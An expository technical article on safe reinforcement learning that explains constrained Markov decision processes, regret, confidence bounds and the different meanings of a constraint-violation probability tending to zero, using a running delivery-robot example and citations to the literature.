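# Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning: When the Probability of Violating a Constraint Provably Tends to Zero During Training

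## Learning under a cost limit: the basic model

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error while respecting a limit on the harm they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent or learner, tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. The safe version adds a second quantity, cost, which might count collisions or measure energy use, and requires the learner to keep it at or below a threshold. A learner that does not yet know what its actions lead to may break this limit while finding out. Theorists therefore try to prove bounds on the probability of such violations, and in some cases to prove that this probability shrinks to zero as training goes on. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving,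 healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models to avoid harmful output among the promising applications.

### Learning by trial and error

At each step, the agent observes a state, which describes the current situation (a robot's position and speed, say), and chooses an action. The environment returns a reward and moves to a new state, usually with some randomness. After a fixed number of steps, H, the episode ends and the next one begins from the starting state. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The agent runs policy π_k in episode k and revises it between episodes using what it has observed. Its aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, averaged over the randomness of both policy and environment (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

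Most of the theory assumes the Markov property: given the present state and action, the future of the system is independent of its past (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). A decision problem with this property is a Markov decision process. This is a strong assumption because the state must include everything relevant. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) mentions a robot that sees only part of a room. Such a robot does not observe its full state, so a theorem about Markov decision processes does not automatically apply to it.

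The learner finds out what an action earns by taking it. If it always repeats whatever has looked best so far, it may never discover something better, and if it keeps experimenting, it wastes episodes on actions it could already have ruled out. A cost limit makes this exploration–exploitation trade-off harder, because the damage happens during the experiments. Bista points out that a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world in order to learn. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, similarly warn that cars could collide during training and that factory robots could break equipment or injure workers.

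### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model for all this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which the literature usually traces to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, motivate it with driving: we want to reach the destination, and we also want to stay on the road, keep to the speed limit and avoid other cars. Each step now produces a cost as well as a reward, and both usually lie between 0 and 1. Write V_r(π) for the reward value of a policy π, meaning its expected total reward over an episode, and V_c(π) for its cost value, the expected total cost. The problem is then

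maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the threshold. The learner knows d. It does not know the transition probabilities, and in most versions it does not know the rewards and costs either. Some papers swap cost for a "utility" that has to stay above a threshold, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

A limit on expected total cost is one way to define safety. Wachi and colleagues count seven common formulations, including a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and a requirement that cost stay under a limit at every step with probability 1. They attribute the popularity of the expected-cost formulation to convenience, because cost value has the same mathematical form as reward value, so the two are easy to combine and existing tools still apply. However, this formulation does not limit the cost of any individual episode.

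Suppose a delivery robot chooses once per episode between driving slow and driving fast. Driving slow earns 0.4 and never causes a collision. Driving fast earns 1 and causes a collision with probability 0.2. Expected collisions per episode may not exceed d = 0.1. There is one state and H = 1, so a policy is a single number p, the probability of choosing fast. Its reward value is 0.4(1 − p) + 1·p = 0.4 + 0.6p, and its cost value is 0.2p. The limit 0.2p ≤ 0.1 gives p ≤ 0.5. Since reward rises with p, the best permitted policy chooses fast half the time and earns 0.7 on average.

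| Probability of fast | Expected reward | Expected collisions | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | yes |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.05 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.10 | yes, exactly |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.15 | no |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | no |

The best policy here randomises between actions. Without a constraint, a Markov decision process of this kind always has a deterministic optimal policy, but Efroni and colleagues stress that this may no longer hold once a constraint is added. If the robot had to commit to a single action, it could only choose slow, and would forgo 0.3 of reward per episode. The usual way to compute an optimal policy is to work backwards from the last step, taking the best action in each state. This fails under the constraint because whether an action keeps the policy within the cost limit depends on how much cost the policy incurs elsewhere. Altman instead uses linear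 programming to solve for the probability of visiting each state and taking each action at each step. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so the objective and constraints are linear, and the policy can be computed from the solution.

If we replace the limit with a fixed penalty λ for each collision, no value of λ singles out the half-and-half policy. Slow is then worth 0.4 and fast is worth 1 − 0.2λ, so the robot should always go fast when λ is below 3 and always go slow when λ is above 3. At exactly 3, every mixture is equally good. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, warn against confusing a CMDP with the unconstrained problem that a fixed penalty produces. They study primal-dual methods, which keep adjusting the penalty during learning.

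### Slack and Slater's condition

The policy of always going slow has a cost of 0, which is 0.1 below the threshold. This gap is the policy's slack. A policy with positive slack is strictly safe. Slater's condition is the assumption that at least one such policy exists: for some policy π and some ξ > 0, V_c(π) ≤ d − ξ. The half-and-half policy satisfies the constraint but has zero slack.

Slack lets a robot experiment before it knows which actions are safe. A robot that knows only that slow is harmless, and that an episode contains at most one collision, can still choose fast a tenth of the time, because even if fast always crashed, expected collisions would be 0.1, which is within the limit. If the threshold were zero, always choosing slow would still satisfy the limit, but with no slack, and any experiment with fast would be a violation if fast ever crashes. In primal-dual proofs, the slack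 condition also bounds the Lagrange multiplier on cost by H/ξ, as Tran and colleagues note, so an algorithm can search a bounded range. In the example the bound is 1/0.1 = 10, and the true multiplier is 3.

The size of the slack affects how hard the learning problem is, and papers differ over which policy's slack they use. Liu and colleagues use the largest slack that any policy attains. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, distinguish that maximum from the slack of the safe policy the learner knows at the start, which may be much smaller. Slater's condition requires only that some policy with positive slack exists, so the condition can hold even if the learner doesn't know which policy is safe.

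In *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) prove bounds on lost reward and total violation even when no strictly safe policy exists, provided the constraints come from a fixed distribution. Their bound on violation still grows with the length of training, but more slowly than the number of episodes.

### How wrong an estimate can be

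The robot does not know that going fast leads to a collision with probability 0.2. It has to estimate this rate from its own attempts, and the dangerous error is to underestimate it. If the robot has seen collisions in 15% of its fast episodes, it will conclude that it can go fast with probability 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. Its true expected number of collisions per episode is then 0.133, above the limit of 0.1.

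Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, bounds the chance of this kind of mistake. Take n independent observations, each between 0 and 1, with the same true mean. The probability that their average falls more than m below the true mean is at most

exp(−2nm²).

For an underestimate of 0.05, as above, the bound is 0.61 after 100 fast episodes, which is close to useless, and 0.007 after 1,000. The bound is also loose, since the actual chance of seeing 15 or fewer collisions in 100 attempts is about 0.13. It is loose because the formula assumes nothing about the distribution beyond its range. Liu and colleagues, among others, use sharper bounds that take the variance into account.

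Turned round, the inequality gives a confidence interval. Fix a failure probability δ and solve for m:

m = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is no higher than the observed average plus the allowance m. For δ = 0.01, m is 0.15 after 100 observations, 0.048 after 1,000 and 0.015 after 10,000, so it shrinks tenfold when the number of observations grows a hundredfold.

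The inequality assumes that n is fixed in advance, but a learner decides how often to go fast by looking at what has happened so far. Proofs handle this by requiring the bound to hold for all the relevant states, actions and sample sizes at once, which means splitting δ among those cases. Liu and colleagues divide it by 200SAH²K², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes. With ten states, ten actions, ten steps and a million episodes, the divisor is 2 × 10¹⁸. Because δ enters the Hoeffding formula only through a logarithm, dividing an overall δ of 0.01 by this number makes the allowance only about three times as wide.

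### Regret and rates of growth

Caution costs reward, and regret is the measure of how much. If π* is the best policy that satisfies the constraint, the regret over K episodes is

Regret(K) = Σ [V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k)], summed over k = 1, …, K.

A robot that always goes slow gets 0.3 less reward per episode than the half-and-half policy, so its regret after 1,000 episodes is 300. A robot that always goes fast has a regret of −300 because it beats the benchmark by ignoring the limit. A regret figure for a constrained problem therefore means little without a figure for violations.

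The always-slow robot never improves, so its regret is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to K. Sublinear regret, written o(K), grows more slowly than K, so regret divided by K tends to zero. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) treat sublinear regret as the mark of efficient exploration, since average reward then approaches that of the best safe policy. According to Murphy, the main quantity of interest in the theory is how fast regret grows.

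Regret bounds are often of order √K, where K is the number of episodes. A regret of √K is 100 after 10,000 episodes, or 0.01 per episode, and 1,000 after a million episodes, or 0.001 per episode. The rate comes from the confidence interval. Estimation error after n observations is of order 1/√n, and the sum of 1/√n for n from 1 to K is about 2√K. For finite problems without constraints, no algorithm's worst-case regret can grow more slowly than √K.

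Theorists write such statements in asymptotic notation, which omits constant factors. Regret is O(√K) if it stays below C√K for some constant C and all sufficiently large K. It is Ω(√K) if it grows at least as fast as √K. The notation Õ(√K) also omits logarithmic factors, including those from splitting δ.

The factors the shorthand omits can be large. For one algorithm that satisfies the constraint in every episode, Zuo and Stradi prove a regret bound whose leading term is H²S√(AK)/ξ, up to constants and logarithms, where ξ is the slack of the policy known to be safe. With ten steps per episode, a hundred states, four actions and a slack of 1, the leading term alone is 20,000√K. If rewards are at most 1 per step, regret cannot exceed 10K, and the leading term drops below that cap only after four million episodes. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but for a robot that will make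 a few thousand deliveries, a √K rate may give no useful guarantee.

### When the policy has to be safe

The constraint V_c(π) ≤ d applies to a single policy, but a learner uses many policies during training. One can require safety at three different times.

The least demanding requirement applies only to the policy returned at the end of training. That policy must respect the limit, but any number of violations is allowed during training, which might take place in a simulator, for instance. Liu and colleagues distinguish two versions for finite CMDPs. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy must be within ε of the best reward and may exceed the cost threshold by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the threshold at all. The relaxed version takes about SAH³/ε² episodes and the strict version about SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²), where ξ is the largest available slack. For the delivery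 robot, the strict version takes about 100 times as many episodes. The relaxed version needs a carefully chosen ε. At ε = 0.1, the robot could go fast every time, with 0.2 expected collisions, and still meet the requirement.

Another goal is safety on average over training. Efroni and colleagues let the learner violate the constraint but require the total violation to grow sublinearly, so that the average excess per episode tends to zero. This guarantee is weaker if safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in the total. In that case, a robot that always goes fast on odd days and slow on even days averages exactly 0.1 collisions and 0.7 reward, even though half of its policies are at twice the limit. Primal-dual methods can oscillate in a similar way, so Tran and colleagues argue that a good average does not guarantee that the single policy eventually deployed is safe. Picking one of the past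 policies at random for each episode would preserve the average but would require storing them all.

The strongest requirement is safety in every episode of training, which is what a vehicle learning on a real road needs. Zuo and Stradi use the term hard constraints for the requirement that, with high probability, every policy from the first episode to the last has an expected cost within the threshold. The probability 1 − δ covers the whole run, so a δ of 0.01 means a 1% chance that any of the policies was ever over the limit. Because the first episode counts, the learner must start with a policy it already knows to be safe. The guarantee limits only expected cost, so a robot that runs the half-and-half policy for 1,000 episodes never violates the constraint, even though it collides about 100 times. A violation probability that tends to zero is a weaker requirement, because it allows violations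 in early episodes as long as they become increasingly rare.

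## What it means for the violation probability to tend to zero

The violation probability p_k is the probability that episode k contains a violation. Whether p_k tends to zero depends on which event counts as a violation and on which random outcomes the probability averages over. Published definitions differ on both points, so the symbol δ can stand for different guarantees in different papers.

### Which event counts

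A policy-level violation occurs in episode k if the policy's expected cost, V_c(π_k), exceeds the threshold d. An event-level violation occurs if something unsafe, such as a collision, happens during the episode. If the delivery robot settles near the half-and-half policy without its expected cost ever exceeding d, its policy-level violation probability is zero, but its probability of a collision stays near 0.1 per episode. For the collision probability to tend to zero too, the robot would have to stop driving fast.

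*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) calls a policy (1 − δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stays within a set of safe states for the whole trajectory. This is stricter than an earlier definition, which required only that each time step, taken separately, be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if an agent has an independent 1% chance of being in an unsafe state at each of 100 steps, each step is safe with probability 0.99, but the whole episode is safe with probability of only about 0.37.

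Limiting expected cost is not equivalent to limiting the probability of an unsafe event, as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, although a limit on a suitable cost can imply a limit on the probability. If the cost is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, the expected cost is at least the probability that any step is unsafe, so keeping the expected cost below 0.01 also keeps the probability below 0.01. But a low probability does not guarantee a low expected cost. A robot that gets stuck in an unsafe area for 100 steps in one episode out of 100 has a 0.01 probability of an unsafe event per episode and an expected cost of 1.

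One can also count a policy as violating only if its excess is larger than some tolerance ε, that is, if V_c(π_k) > d + ε. A robot that treats its observed collision rate as the true rate, as in the earlier example of the 15% estimate, exceeds the limit whenever the observed rate is below the true rate of 0.2. The chance of this is 0.46 after 100 fast trips and 0.496 after 10,000. More data does not reduce this chance, because the estimate remains about as likely to be too low as too high. But the error does get smaller, so the chance that expected collisions exceed 0.11 falls from 0.36 after 100 fast trips to 0.07 after 1,000 and a few in a million after 10,000. So p_k tends to zero for a tolerance of 0.01 and to one half for a tolerance of zero.

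If the robot drives fast with probability 0.5 + 5/k in each episode k from episode 10 on, its expected cost is exactly d + 1/k. The excess over the limit d tends to zero, but with no tolerance every one of these episodes is a violation. With a tolerance of 0.01, the last violation occurs in episode 99. Proofs that aim at strict safety therefore need a safety margin, so that the learner approaches the limit from below.

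### Which randomness the probability covers

The policy π_k depends on random data from earlier episodes. V_c(π_k) averages over what may happen in episode k, but it still varies with those data. The policy-level p_k is the probability, over the data and any random choices the algorithm makes, that V_c(π_k) is above d. The event-level p_k also averages over what may happen in episode k.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a policy-level guarantee in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm draws many candidate models of the environment and accepts a policy only if it would be safe under all of them. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the algorithm runs has an expected cost within the threshold. One δ covers the chance of misleading data, and the other covers the chance that no sampled model is close to the truth. The theorem does not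 bound the chance of a crash on a particular drive.

Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, defined δ-safety in the way closest to common usage in this field. An algorithm is δ-safe if, "with probability at least 1 − δ, for all time steps t", the policy it executes has a long-run average cost within every threshold. Here δ bounds the chance that the algorithm ever executes a policy whose average cost exceeds a threshold, whereas for Paternain and colleagues it bounds the chance that a single trajectory leaves the safe set. An algorithm that always runs the half-and-half policy is δ-safe for every δ in Zheng and Ratliff's sense, but if "safe" means free of collisions, that policy is only 0.9-safe in the sense of Paternain and colleagues.

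Both kinds of probability can appear in one theorem. Mestres and colleagues allow a constraint such as "the probability of a collision during an episode is at most 5%", and bound the chance that the learner's policies break this constraint by more than a tolerance. If that chance is 1%, in 99% of training runs the robot may still collide in about one of every 20 episodes.

### Five guarantees in order

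Once the event and the randomness are fixed, one can compare guarantees by what they require of p_k:

- **Vanishing average:** the average of p_1, …, p_K tends to zero as K grows.
- **Vanishing probability:** p_k tends to zero.
- **Finite sum:** p_1 + p_2 + … is finite.
- **Whole-run bound:** the probability of any violation, ever, is at most δ.
- **Certainty:** with probability one there is no violation.

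Certainty implies the other four. A finite sum implies a vanishing probability, which implies a vanishing average, and neither implication holds in reverse. A whole-run bound with a fixed positive δ does not imply even a vanishing average, and a finite sum does not imply the whole-run bound. The following violation patterns are counterexamples.

| Pattern of violations | Average → 0 | p_k → 0 | Finite sum | Any violation has probability ≤ 0.05 |
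|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly episodes 1, 4, 9, 16, … are unsafe | yes | no | no | no |
| Independent, p_k = 1/k | yes | yes | no | no |
| Independent, p_k = 1/k² | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A 5% chance that every episode is unsafe | no | no | no | yes |
| Independent, p_k = 0.03/k² | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If violations occur in exactly the episodes whose numbers are perfect squares, the first million episodes contain 1,000 violations, or 0.1%, and the fraction keeps falling. But p_k is 1 at every perfect square and 0 elsewhere, so it has no limit. The total number of violations over K episodes grows like √K, a rate theorists usually regard as good. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) proves the corresponding fact for reward: an algorithm can satisfy a regret bound and still make infinitely many serious mistakes. In its example of drug treatment, an optimal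 regret bound would not prevent infinitely many patients from receiving the worst possible treatment.

A bound on total violation usually shows only that the average vanishes. If the positive excesses over the threshold add up to at most R in K episodes, then at most R/ε episodes can exceed it by ε or more. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) use this argument in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* to show that the fraction of such episodes vanishes under their algorithm. Their bound on R grows like K^0.93, which makes the guarantee weak at realistic training lengths. If we set the constants to 1, the bound on the fraction of episodes with an excess of 0.1 or more drops below one half only after about 4 × 10¹⁸ episodes. In their simulations, the algorithm did better than the theory suggests.

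When violations are independent and p_k = 1/k, the expected number in the first million episodes is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000, or about 14.4. It reaches 21.3 after a billion episodes and grows without limit. The chance of at least one violation between episodes N + 1 and 2N is exactly one half for every N, so after a million episodes a robot still has an even chance of another violation in the next million. With p_k = 1/k², the expected number over an infinite run is π²/6, or about 1.64, and the chance of any violation after episode 1,000 is below 0.001. The difference between the two sequences matters most where harm is irreversible, because the chance of surviving an infinite run then depends on every p_k.

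The whole-run bound, by contrast, limits the probability that a run goes wrong, but not how badly it goes wrong. Suppose a robot's early data are misleading with probability 0.05, and that it violates the limit in every episode if they are and in none otherwise. Then p_k stays at 0.05, and the expected number of violations in a million episodes is 50,000. A real learner might correct its mistake, but the bound does not require this.

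Some theorems combine features of several guarantees. The algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with an estimation phase, during which its policies may be unsafe. With probability at least 1 − δ, every later policy is safe, and the total violation is at most a constant times the length of the estimation phase, however long training continues. Unlike a whole-run bound with a small δ, this guarantee allows many early violations. But after the estimation phase, the theorem shows only that p_k is at most δ, which does not shrink as training continues.

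A learner that relies on random data can rarely be certain of staying safe. Kitamura and colleagues require safety in every episode and do not attach a probability to that requirement. But when a learner has to estimate costs, errors in its estimates can normally lead to a violation with some probability. The always-slow robot is certain to stay safe because it has nothing to estimate.

### When violations stop: the Borel–Cantelli lemma

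By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, if p_1 + p_2 + … is finite, then with probability one only finitely many violations occur. This is because the sum equals the expected total number of violations, whether or not violations in different episodes are independent, and that expected total would be infinite if there were any positive chance of infinitely many violations.

The lemma has a partial converse. If violations in different episodes are independent and the p_k sum to infinity, then infinitely many violations occur with probability one. This applies to the robot with p_k = 1/k above. It often does not apply to real learners, because one misleading batch of data can make many consecutive policies unsafe.

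Without independence, violations may stop even though the sum is infinite. Suppose a single random number u, uniform between 0 and 1, measures how good the robot's early data are, and episode k contains a violation exactly when u < 1/k. Then p_k is again 1/k and the expected total is infinite, but for any positive u the violations end by episode 1/u. The sequence p_k alone therefore does not determine whether violations stop. However, if violations stop with probability one, p_k must tend to zero.

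Exploration is one reason why violations might not stop. Dann and colleagues consider problems with two actions and no constraint, and argue that a learner can achieve sublinear expected regret on all of them only if it tries both actions infinitely often with probability one. If one of the actions has a fixed chance of causing harm, such a learner will cause harm infinitely often. It can still make the harm rare, for example by trying the action with probability 1/k in episode k. A robot that drives fast on this schedule expects about 2.9 collisions in its first million episodes.

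Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, apply the lemma to a related problem, in which a learner tries to maximise the probability of reaching a target state. They define asymptotic convergence to mean that the value of the learner's policy tends to the optimal value "with probability 1". Under this definition, every policy can still be slightly worse than optimal, just as an expected cost of d + 1/k always exceeds the limit d, even though the excess tends to zero. They prove the stronger result that, from some stage on, the learner produces only optimal policies.

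In stage k, their algorithm collects enough data for the stage's failure probability to be at most 1/2^k, once k is large enough. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail. They stress that bounding the error in each stage would not be enough, because the errors could add up to infinity. The same argument would apply to violations, but their theorem concerns the policy that each stage outputs, and the learner explores in a simulator without a cost limit.

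The number of failures can be finite and still large, and the lemma does not give the stage at which the last one occurs. Here that stage depends on the gap between the best policy and the runner-up, which is not available to the learner. For a problem with five states, two actions and probabilities in multiples of one tenth, the worst-case bound on that gap is about 10⁻²⁹. With that bound, the proof applies only from about stage 97 on. In experiments on nine standard benchmarks, the learned policy typically reached its final accuracy at stage 2.

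### Counting errors of every size

A guarantee that counts only violations above a tolerance ε, which the designer chooses in advance, can also permit smaller violations for ever. Many learning theorems give PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees of this kind: with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with an error above ε is at most some finite bound. Dann and colleagues point out that an algorithm can meet this requirement with an error above ε/2 in every episode, and that many algorithms do stop improving once their error is within ε. Applied to a cost limit with ε = 0.01, the requirement would permit the cost to exceed the limit by 0.005 in every episode.

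They propose a stronger requirement, Uniform-PAC, under which the bound on the number of errors larger than ε must hold for all ε > 0 at once and may grow only polynomially in 1/ε. Since only finitely many errors can exceed any given ε, the error tends to zero with probability at least 1 − δ. In *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) extended the definition to constrained problems by counting excess cost in the same way as lost reward. They describe their algorithm as the first to meet it in an unknown CMDP. A learner can satisfy Uniform-PAC and still violate the constraint in every episode. For example, if its cost in episode k is d + 1/k, the excess is larger than ε in fewer than 1/ε episodes but never reaches zero.

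Uniform-PAC also does not limit when large errors happen. If the bound is 100/ε² and errors cannot exceed 1, as many as 100 errors of nearly the maximum size could occur after a billion good episodes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, regard this as unacceptable in clinical trials, where treatment should improve as evidence accumulates. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in reward in every round t stay below a limit that shrinks as t grows. The fastest rate any algorithm can guarantee is about 1/√t. Algorithms that permanently discard inferior actions achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors, but Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that optimistic algorithms, which favour actions that might still turn out well, cannot.

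Their guarantee concerns reward, but the same requirement could be applied to excess cost. It would rule out the large violations late in training that Uniform-PAC allows. It would still allow a small excess in every episode, and the guarantee could fail in a fraction δ of training runs.

### Confidence levels that shrink

A learner that uses confidence intervals can make p_k tend to zero by demanding more confidence as training goes on. In episode k it computes its allowance for uncertainty with a failure probability δ_k in place of a fixed δ. If the policy is safe whenever the interval holds, then p_k ≤ δ_k. A convenient choice is

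δ_k = 6δ / (π²k²).

These levels add up to exactly δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. This guarantees that p_k tends to zero, that the number of violations is finite with probability one, and that the probability of ever violating the constraint is at most δ.

This is cheap for the same reason as splitting δ among many cases: only the logarithm of 1/δ_k enters Hoeffding's allowance. With the schedule above,

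ln(1/δ_k) = ln(1/δ) + 2 ln k + 0.5, approximately.

For δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 4.6 for a single fixed interval and 32.7 in episode one million. This makes the allowance about 2.7 times as wide for the same number of observations n, so the learner needs about seven times as many observations to get the same width. The allowance still shrinks to zero because n usually grows much faster than ln k.

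However, the schedule must not fall too fast. If a robot used δ_k = 1/2^k in every episode, ln(1/δ_k) would grow in proportion to k, and by episode one million the allowance would be nearly 400 times as wide as at δ = 0.01. Palasamudram and colleagues can use this schedule because they apply it to stages and can run as many simulations in each stage as the confidence level requires.

Zheng and Ratliff use a 1/k² schedule, indexed by the time step t at which an episode starts. The probability that any of their intervals fails at step t is at most 6δ/(π²t²). Their interval formula contains the logarithm of t³. Two powers of t make the sum of the failure probabilities finite, and the third accounts for every possible number of observations up to time t. With ten states, four actions, one constraint and δ = 0.05, lengthening the run from a thousand steps to a million makes the interval about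 31% wider for the same number of observations.

Their proof therefore gives a stronger guarantee than their definition of δ-safety requires. Each new policy is safe if the intervals hold when the learner computes it, so its violation probability is at most 6δ/(π²t²), which tends to zero. Episodes also grow longer, so if the basic block of exploration is 100 steps, episode 10 starts after 4,500 steps. With δ = 0.05, the bound at that point is about 1.5 in a billion. This guarantee assumes that the problem is finite, that the learner knows all the transition probabilities and starts with a safe policy, and that its cautious optimisation problem always has a solution.

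A learner that needs only the whole-run bound can use even narrower confidence intervals. Dann and colleagues use intervals that hold for all sample sizes n simultaneously. Covering every n adds only a 2 ln ln n term to the width formula, which is about 5.3 after a million observations and 6.6 after a trillion. But δ stays fixed, so these intervals alone do not make p_k tend to zero.

### Runs of known length

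The conversion is simpler if the number of episodes K is known in advance. If a theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that no violation occurs in K episodes, we can set δ = 1/K. The expected number of violations is then at most 1, because it is at most K times the probability that any violation occurs. With δ = 0.05 and a million episodes, the same calculation gives a bound of 50,000. Reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million again has a logarithmic effect, since ln(1/δ) rises from 3.0 to 13.8 and the allowance becomes about 2.1 times as wide.

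Here "tends to zero" instead means that the failure probability, 1/K, is smaller for longer training runs. Within a run of a million episodes, the bound on p_k stays at one in a million from the first episode to the last. The operator cannot simply extend the run, because the intervals depend on K. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues remark that earlier algorithms for learning in CMDPs all assume a fixed run length.

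If a theorem covers only one policy update at a time, the failure probabilities add up, and the designer has to divide the total among the updates. In the theorem of Mestres and colleagues, a failure probability of δ̄ per update becomes Kδ̄ over K updates. To keep the total at 0.05 over 10,000 updates, δ̄ must be 5 × 10⁻⁶. The number of trial episodes needed to estimate the constraint in each update grows with ln(4/δ̄), which is 13.6 here and would be 4.4 if there were only one update. Covering 10,000 updates instead of one therefore takes about three times as many trial episodes per update.

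When K is unknown, a learner can restart with planned lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., each time setting δ to one over the planned length. The failure probabilities of these stages have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages contain a violation. However, each stage can add up to one expected violation, so the bound on the expected total is about 20 for the first million episodes and grows without limit as training continues. Setting δ to one over the square of the planned length limits the expected total to 2 but widens the allowance by a further factor of about 1.4. Restarting also reduces reward. If regret in each stage grows like the square root of its length, restarting multiplies the overall regret bound by about 2.4.

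## Why a guarantee on expected performance is not enough

Theorems about learning in CMDPs usually show that regret grows slowly, that reward converges to that of the best permitted policy, or that expected cost stays within the threshold. A learner can achieve all three and still be unsafe in 10% of episodes, however long it trains.

### Collisions that never stop

Suppose the delivery robot has a third option, a shortcut that earns 0.7 but always ends in a collision. If it takes the shortcut every time, it earns exactly the optimal reward and has zero regret from the first episode on. Guarantees on reward alone therefore do not limit even the expected cost.

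A limit of 0.1 expected collisions rules out this policy but still permits the half-and-half policy, which collides with probability 0.1 in every episode. That policy has about a 0.5% chance of completing 50 episodes without a collision.

When slow and fast are the only options, low regret makes these collisions unavoidable. Let q_k be the collision probability of the policy in episode k. Its expected reward is 0.4 + 3q_k, which is 0.3 − 3q_k short of the optimum, so

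Regret(K) = 0.3K − 3(q_1 + … + q_K).

The best permitted policy collides with probability 0.1, the most the constraint allows. Regret per episode can therefore tend to zero only if the average collision probability tends to 0.1. If the collision probability tends to zero instead, regret per episode tends to 0.3, whichever learning algorithm is used.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) object in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that an expected-cost limit can allow a violation in every trajectory, as long as the total stays below the threshold. They consider such a limit unsuitable for driving, where even one collision with a pedestrian is unacceptable.

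### What an average says about single episodes

An expected cost does say something about individual episodes. If an episode's cost C is never negative, Markov's inequality states that

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a

for every a > 0. The reason is that episodes costing a or more contribute at least a · P(C ≥ a) to the average. With an expected cost of at most 25, no more than half of all episodes can cost 50 or more, and no more than a tenth can cost 250 or more. But at the budget itself, a = 25, the bound is 1 and says nothing. If costs are whole numbers, the smallest overrun is 26, and the bound only improves to 25/26, or about 0.96.

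Policies can come very close to these bounds. Each of the following meets an expected-cost limit of 25.

| Cost of an episode | Expected cost | Episodes over 25 | Average overrun when over | Expected overrun per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25 | 25 | 0% | none | 0 |
| 26 with probability 0.96, otherwise 0 | 24.96 | 96% | 1 | 0.96 |
| 250 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 25 | 10% | 225 | 22.5 |

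The second policy exceeds the budget slightly almost every time, while the third rarely exceeds it but then incurs a cost ten times the budget. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticise expected cost for treating rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal. They propose also measuring the longest run of unsafe steps in each episode, averaged over episodes.

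Trained agents show the same gap. In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to reach goals without touching other objects, with each step of contact costing 1. A standard method that adjusts a multiplier on cost kept the average cost per episode near the limit of 15, but about 35% of episodes exceeded that limit. Their method, which constrains a quantile of the cost distribution, kept that share close to the target, set at either 10% or 20%, but earned less reward.

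A policy's expected overrun can also rise even as it exceeds its budget less often. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a comparison on a simulated four-legged walker in which one method exceeded its budget in 18.4% of episodes and another in 35.6%. Their expected overruns were nearly the same, about 2.2, because the first method's violations were about twice as large. Adding a penalty on cost lowered the first method's violation rate from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised its expected overrun from 1.56 to 2.23.

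A plot of average cost does not show such differences. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) could not reconstruct the worst episodes from the training logs of OmniSafe, a widely used software library, because the logs did not include the costs of individual episodes.

### A penalty in the reward has the same gap

An agent trained with a fixed penalty λ per unit of cost, instead of a limit, maximises V_r(π) − λV_c(π), which depends on cost only through its average. If the three policies in the table earn the same reward, the first and third score equally on this objective for every λ. The second scores 0.04λ higher because its average cost is 0.04 lower, even though it goes over budget in 96% of episodes.

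The designer could penalise the unsafe event itself, with a penalty of λ times its probability. This targets the right quantity, but the designer still has to find the right λ. For the delivery robot, no λ makes the half-and-half policy the only optimal one. Chen and colleagues point out that, outside special cases such as convex problems, no fixed λ is guaranteed to solve the constrained problem. Paternain and colleagues add that large safety weights can produce agents that are safe because they never attempt the task.

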